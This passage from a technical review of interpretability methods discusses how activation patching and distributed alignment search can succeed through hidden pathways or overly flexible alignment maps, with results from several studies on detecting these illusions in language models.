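where u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to h. They then measured the change in the second-to-last layer. All six models tested resisted small displacements.

The safe distance varied so much with direction that the researchers gave up on a single threshold for all directions. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it at very small angles. Measured by the change in next-word probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. In Gemma-2-9B, random directions typically had less effect than directions for wealth and gender, which the researchers had found by comparing contrasting prompts.

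They also tested mixtures of two directions. If a model responds only to the overall size of a displacement, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same angle as either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe departures from this with an exponent p, which is 2 when only size matters. It was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for the contrasting ones. In their formula, the sine of the angle has to be larger for an equal mixture by a factor of

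2^(1/2 − 1/p),

or about 5 percent at p = 2.3. The models thus seem to treat some directions as special, but the effect is small. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results, whereas the later study found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B. The two used different methods, so they do not directly contradict each other.

An intervention that changes a model's predictions more than a random displacement does is also not necessarily unusually disruptive. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee in which a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance did. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic displacements.

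### Why a flat response is not an attractor

When an intervention barely changes a network's output, the activations can seem to have returned to their original state, as they would in an attractor network, but they may still be displaced. Suppose a later layer computes tanh(5s) from a coordinate s. If an intervention lowers s from 1 to 0.8, the result falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993. However, s is still 0.8, and any other layer that uses s directly receives the lower value.

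In a transformer, the residual stream carries a displacement forward unless a later block cancels it. A small change in the last layer does not prove cancellation, because later blocks may have added vectors large enough to make the displacement negligible by comparison. To show recovery, researchers would need to track the displacement from layer to layer and show that states pushed in different directions converge. Even that would not demonstrate an attractor, which requires dynamics that act repeatedly on the same state, because activity in a transformer passes once through a series of different layers.

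### Hidden pathways

A displacement can also change the output through units or connections that are inactive on natural inputs, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example is a network with four inputs and three ReLU units, whose activities add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural patterns. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds it to the patterns for B.

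| Input to the network | Activity of the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First A pattern, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A pattern, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B pattern, (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B pattern, patched | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B pattern, patched | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The first patched pattern gets its whole score from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural pattern. Because both patched patterns still count as A, the experiment appears to confirm that the added vector carries the difference between the classes.

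To check this explanation, Grant and colleagues moved the patched pattern to the nearest mixture of natural A patterns, and the score fell to zero. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the same correction removes the score of the second patched pattern, whose score came from a unit that A patterns do use. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average A pattern, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as A either.

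A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, which receives input from the third unit and from a context signal. The first patched pattern still gives A when the signal is 0.5 but gives C when it is 0.9, although no natural pattern would give C at that level. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss this dormant change. Ruling out such changes completely would require testing every possible context.

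### A penalty on divergence

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they take natural states in which the variables already have the values that the patched state should have. The average of these states, h_CL, serves as a target. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where the last term is the cosine similarity. An adjustable weight sets its strength relative to the original training objective.

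In a language model based on Llama, small penalty weights reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers then tested a version that penalises only the coordinates assigned to variables, using artificial data with ten classes defined by two meaningful coordinates, plus 16 coordinates of noise. Training with the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both methods had accuracy above 99 percent.

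The penalty also helped when the researchers trained the rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variance in accuracy on the new group. Some of those runs used the penalty and others did not, so its other effects could explain part of this relationship.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence and does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The target may also be unnatural. On the circle, the average of (r, 0) and (0, r) is (r/2, r/2), which lies well inside the circle. In the four-input network, the average A pattern does not belong to class A.

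### How common are these illusions?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching a direction can succeed through a dormant pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the readout ignores it. Unit 2 is 0 for every natural input, but a positive value would make the readout answer "are". Patching either unit alone has no effect on the answer. But patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a plural source moves a singular target from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Unit 2 is now positive, so the answer changes to "are". The patch works because the direction combines a unit that carries the information with one that affects the output.

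Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, disputing how often this happens in practice. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows which mechanism a successful intervention uses in an ordinary language model.

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to create cases with a known answer. Their preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), covers 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations and has not been replicated. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in one task and continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she" in the other.

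Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than u·x ever gets on the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts but can become active after an intervention. Its output went to one of four places:

- Silent: the unit affects the answer directly.
- Hijacked: it drives one existing neuron.
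- Distributed: it drives 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: it drives 128 existing neurons but never pushes any of them outside its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off. If an intervention gave the required answer only when those units were on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Their own detection method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, does not use this label. After an intervention, it reruns the later layers while keeping each neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much the decision's margin, the difference between the output scores for the two answers, shrinks relative to a typical natural margin. If clamping the neurons reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and a typical natural margin is 3, the contribution is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A variant first projects the later activity onto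 nearby natural activity, which can also remove unusual combinations of neuron activity.

They compared this with two measures of how far the patched state lies from natural states: the distance to its nearest neighbour and the distance from a flat surface fitted to its neighbours. The table gives the AUROC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes from all successes, across models and pathway types.

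| Method | Task | Pathway visible in single units | All neurons in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two distances | He or she | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| The two distances | Is or are | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | He or she | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Clamping | Is or are | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection and clamping | He or she | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Projection and clamping | Is or are | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

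On the pronoun task, both distances were below 0.5 for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small displacement change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. A researcher who trusted only interventions that stayed close to natural activity would therefore have kept many wrong-mechanism successes.

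Clamping scores high partly because it switches off a silent planted unit, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore regard the in-range pathways as the informative test. On those pathways, clamping reached 0.94 for GPT-2 on the is-or-are task but only 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task. Projection raised the Qwen2.5-7B score only to 0.48.

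DAS readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with pathways visible in single units, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from these pathways. On the is-or-are task, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange intervention accuracy therefore did not guarantee that DAS had found the model's own mechanism.

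The researchers also tried penalizing unnatural activity in the GPT-2 layers after the intervention. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

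The exact figures are not robust. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

### Rates in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in the same models without planted units. They counted successes in which clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model and task, and Qwen2.5-7B had none.

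Liu and Chen then barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the strongest components of the activity, so that it had to search where an illusion seemed more likely. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one component barred, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of the successes met the criterion for an illusion. They take this as a sign that the genuine signal extends over many directions. The result favours the view that success in an unexpected direction is often not an illusion.

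Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. About 30 percent of its successes on the is-or-are task met the criterion: 49 of 154 with one component barred and 47 of 155 with four. On the pronoun task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may react to the clamping in ways that exaggerate its effect.

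The low rates elsewhere apply only to pathways that the criterion can detect. In the models with planted units, the criterion caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed in range. The method also clamps only neurons in the feedforward blocks at the last token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other positions. These results therefore don't settle the dispute over how common these illusions are when they arise from combinations of normally active neurons.

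### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

An intervention can also give the right answer because the researcher's own tool does the computation. DAS normally uses a rotation to connect a network's activity with the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it:

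- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This can happen because of the second and third assumptions. Since every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from that state. After a swap, the inverse map can produce a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to turn that state into an output, because the map has already carried out the algorithm.

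Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by also testing networks that could not do the task. Their flexible map was a reversible neural network. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items both matched or both differed. The flexible map reached more than 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy even when the small network had random weights. In a trained network, the flexible map worked almost perfectly in all three layers, while a linear map worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. The linear map's result alone could suggest that the variables were no longer there in the third layer.

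The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". An algorithm that tracks the order of the names fitted randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. It also fitted trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately.

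In practice, a flexible map does not always achieve the fit the theorem guarantees. In the comparison task, an algorithm that first copies one of the items stayed near 50 percent, probably because the map was too small. In the sentence task, maps trained on one set of names failed on different names, which suggests they had partly memorised the training examples.

Linear maps followed the language model's own progress during training more closely. Yet they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network and testing the map on new names can reveal a map that computes the answer itself. A hidden pathway could pass both checks, because it belongs to the trained network and may respond to new names in the same way.
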